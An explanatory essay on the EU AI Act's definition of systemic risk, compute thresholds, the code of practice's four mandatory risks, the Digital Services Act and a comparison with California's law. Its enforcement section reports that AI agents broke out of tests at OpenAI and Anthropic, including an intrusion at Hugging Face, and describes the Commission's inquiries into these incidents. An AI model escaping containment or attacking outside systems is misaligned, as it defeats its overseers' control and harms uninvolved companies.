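- The most advanced models pose a significantly higher level of this risk. Suppose an older model gives a would-be poisoner a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a new one gives him a 1 in 100 chance. The risk is then specific to the new model. If both gave him a 1 in 100 chance, it would not be, although the public would be in more danger.
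- The most advanced models have the capability that creates the risk, even if other models have it too. Writing text would be enough, so false answers and discrimination could easily count.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broadest meaning of systemic risk but conclude that the Act requires a higher level of risk. Under official guidelines, high-impact capabilities are specific to the most advanced models, and according to the Act's introductory notes, called recitals, systemic risk increases with capability.

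The definition's reference to the Union market could also be read too narrowly. The EU passed the Act largely under its power to regulate trade between member states, and a judge who took the phrase literally might ignore damage to elections unless it also cost businesses money. Hacker and colleagues argue that the market includes the legal rights on which it depends. This reading seems better, because the definition lists harm to fundamental rights as one way of affecting the market.

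The Act's recitals give examples of systemic risks, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces. The examples include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, the spread of false or discriminatory content, and an event that starts a chain reaction affecting up to "an entire city". The last example is the closest the Act comes to the meaning of systemic risk in finance.

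### Which models the rules cover

A company could argue for years about whether its model meets this definition, so the AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and it can change the threshold as technology improves.

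In July 2025 the threshold covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). But computing power is an imperfect indicator of danger. Hacker and colleagues note that developers have learned to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a model below the threshold may now do what once required a model above it.

### What their developers have to do

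Developers of general-purpose models have duties on transparency and copyright. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 jurisdictions, which did not include the United States or China, and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to carry out such tests.

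A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company identifies the risks, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until they are. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, says the process applies to releases and to other major decisions, such as starting a large training run. Before putting a model on the market, the company must send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules.

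Companies that sign the code always have to assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm: the model makes an attack or accident much easier to cause, or much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

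American laws on catastrophic risk have close equivalents of the first three. Manipulation is the main addition, because it can seriously harm a democracy without killing anyone or damaging property.

Companies also have to consider other possible risks, including discrimination, environmental damage, harm to public mental health and the concentration of power, and decide which of them meet the definition. Hacker and colleagues worry that in practice companies will concentrate on the four named risks. Those four cover only part of what researchers discuss. The 2024 taxonomy lists 13 categories drawn from 86 academic works, including economic disruption and environmental harm. It doesn't rate how plausible each danger is, so its length isn't by itself a reason to add more compulsory risks.

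As in California, each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk. The European rules are stricter in another way, because the Commission can run its own tests on a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show compliance with the Act another way. Hacker and colleagues write that signatories are legally presumed to comply, but under the 2026 amendment such codes give no presumption of conformity. Signing therefore makes compliance easier to demonstrate but doesn't guarantee it.

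### Other EU laws on systemic risk

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, takes a simpler approach. It doesn't define systemic risk. Instead, it requires any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
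- gender-based violence and harm to public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

A platform cannot avoid these duties by showing that its technology is old or that a smaller competitor does the same damage. Hacker and colleagues therefore think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The DSA's weakness is that it doesn't define systemic risk, so companies and officials have to negotiate what belongs on the list. Environmental damage, for instance, isn't listed, but some scholars think it qualifies because it harms health.

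The EU's 2010 financial law defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. This definition specifies the system at risk and the damage that matters, and it would apply whether the disruption began at the most sophisticated bank or at a small one. The AI Act's definition instead starts with the capabilities of the models that might cause the harm.

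### Dangers from ordinary models

Hacker and colleagues mainly object that a model can do widespread harm because many institutions depend on it, even if it is far from the most advanced. They point to image generators well behind the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures, and to old AI systems in banks that keep failing. A danger could also stop counting as systemic when newer models overtake the one that causes it, even if just as many people still use that model. The fixed threshold of 10^25 calculations reduces this problem, because an old model that passed it stays above it. The model's developer could still argue that it no longer has high-impact capabilities.

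The systemic-risk rules would not cover the hiring software in the study by Bommasani and colleagues, because it could do only one task and so was not general-purpose. The rules for high-risk uses would cover such software from December 2027. They should make a developer look for bias in each system, but they don't require anyone to examine what happens to applicants when many employers use the same supplier.

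### False answers under both laws

Suppose a chatbot gives millions of people plausible but false information about when and how to vote. Nobody intends this, so it doesn't fit the code's description of manipulation.

Under the DSA, the result depends on where people use the chatbot. If a company builds it into a search engine with more than 45 million users, the company must assess and reduce the danger to elections. If the chatbot falsely says that someone committed a crime, that counts as a risk to fundamental rights. These rules would not cover the same chatbot on a small website. Large chatbots may increasingly fall under the DSA in their own right. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reports that in spring 2026 the Commission said ChatGPT should count as a large search engine.

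The false answers clearly meet two parts of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, since they can spread through products built on the model, and harm to elections is harm to society as a whole. They may not meet another part, which requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models, because these models tend to make fewer errors. Hacker and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 gave false output in 40% of cases and its successor, GPT-4, in 29%.

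A more advanced model could still mislead more people if its mistakes were more convincing. If users believed 10% of the older model's false answers and 20% of the newer one's, 4 out of every 100 answers from the older model would mislead them, compared with almost 6 from the newer one. Hacker and colleagues accept this argument but think it leaves only a "narrow road" to treating false answers as a systemic risk. Oddly, the argument also means that a developer that made its model more accurate without making it more persuasive could have no duty to assess the remaining errors.

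Discrimination at scale fits the legal definitions of systemic risk more easily. The DSA covers it as a risk to fundamental rights. Evidence is mixed on whether bias grows with a model's size, but Hacker and colleagues think such discrimination qualifies under the AI Act because people use the most advanced models for so many purposes and trust them more.

If a large platform uses AI, the 2026 amendment makes the platform's DSA assessment the starting point, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. This avoids duplicate paperwork. But Hacker and colleagues warn that this approach will work only if companies study the model and the platform together, because a recommendation algorithm can show one false answer to millions of people.

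### The effects of lawful AI

Lund's *Collective Societal Risks*, a 2026 analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues that EU rules leave a wider gap because they mostly apply when something is illegal or clearly harms an individual. Many effects of AI meet neither condition. A company can lawfully choose which products, news or videos to show first, and each choice may only slightly change what a person does. Over years, these choices can change how a whole population behaves, and the result is hard to trace to one company or one breach of the law.

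Some of Lund's examples are economic. Companies may compete less on price and quality and more on control of people's attention. An exporter could be legally free to sell in a country and still find no customers there, because an algorithm never shows people the exporter's products. This would work much like a trade barrier, although no government had imposed one.

EU law partly covers the effects of lawful features on society, because the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess how features such as recommendation systems affect elections and public health. But each platform assesses only its own service, and smaller companies don't have to assess theirs. If 50 companies each have a small influence on public opinion, the total effect could be large without any of them finding a significant risk.

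Lund wants officials to recognise these risks under the AI Act and the DSA, get better access to companies' data, and develop better ways to measure slow effects. She doesn't ask for a new law. These steps are a reasonable place to start, because a new duty to prevent cumulative harm would be hard to enforce before anyone could measure the harm.

### The case for a narrow trigger

The strongest argument for the computing threshold is that people can check it. Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how many calculations it will need, but nobody can calculate how much the model will weaken trust in elections. The AI Act requires thresholds to be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and systemic risk, so lawmakers meant the figure as a quick way to find models that need closer examination.

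A narrow trigger also spares small companies and lets a limited number of officials concentrate on the most likely sources of danger. Hacker and colleagues accept all of this, but they object that the Act uses the same test, whether a model is among the most advanced, to decide both which companies have duties and which risks count.

Defining systemic risk and choosing which developers have to comply are separate decisions. One model might be trained with 1.1 × 10^25 calculations and used by a few laboratories, while another is trained with 0.9 × 10^25 and used by thousands of hospitals that rely on it. There are good practical reasons to automatically require an assessment only from the developer above the threshold. But the hospitals' model isn't necessarily safe, and the Commission might have to designate it as a systemic risk because of its impact. Even then, its developer could argue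 that the risks were not specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues would remove that argument by defining systemic risk broadly and listing separately which developers have to comply.

### Enforcement and the dispute over testing

Until August 2026 the Commission had little power to make companies cooperate. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered officials access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not given them access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

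The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

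The agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic soon became the first serious test of these powers. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) says both companies had told the Commission about incidents before making them public. But in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said officials had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

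The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were studying the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California.

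The companies may have a good defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the rules don't apply to a model still in testing. A Commission official partly agreed, saying in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

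This would make a company's duties depend partly on luck. The Act would apply if an agent escaped and attacked a European company, but not if the same agent attacked a company with no European business or if somebody stopped it in time, even though the developer had been just as careless.

The Commission has another argument that avoids this problem. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) points out that developers of models with systemic risk must also assess risks that arise during development. A company that already sells such a model in Europe could therefore have broken the rules by testing it carelessly, wherever the victims were. This argument is strongest for a model that was on sale when the test took place. OpenAI never intended to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, so the argument is weaker in that case.

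### Europe's test and a fixed threshold

California's law avoids part of this dispute because it expressly requires large developers to report on the risks from models they use internally. Its definition of catastrophic risk is also much narrower than Europe's definition of systemic risk. The table compares them, assuming in the first four cases that the model is large enough for both laws to apply.

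| Case | Catastrophic risk in California? | Systemic risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps a terrorist kill 60 people with a nerve agent | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot advice leads to 600 separate deaths over two years | No | Possibly, as harm to public health |
| Someone uses a model to manipulate millions of voters | No | Yes |
| A chatbot's honest mistakes weaken trust in elections | No | Doubtful |
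| A small hiring model rejects the same people everywhere | No | No |

Unlike California's definition, the EU's test can cover many separate deaths, as well as harms such as voter manipulation that neither injure anyone nor damage property. But the EU's test also gives companies more room to argue that a risk falls outside it. The developer of the chatbot in the second case could say that older chatbots give equally bad advice, so the risk isn't specific to advanced models. In California, a developer can't avoid assessing the nerve agent risk by pointing to an older model that is just as dangerous.

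The EU's test could therefore weaken as a dangerous ability spreads. Once older and cheaper models can do the same damage as the newest ones, the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, even though more people can cause it. This matters more for discrimination, false answers and harm to mental health, where a company first has to decide whether the definition applies, than for the four risks named in the code, which signatories have to assess every time.
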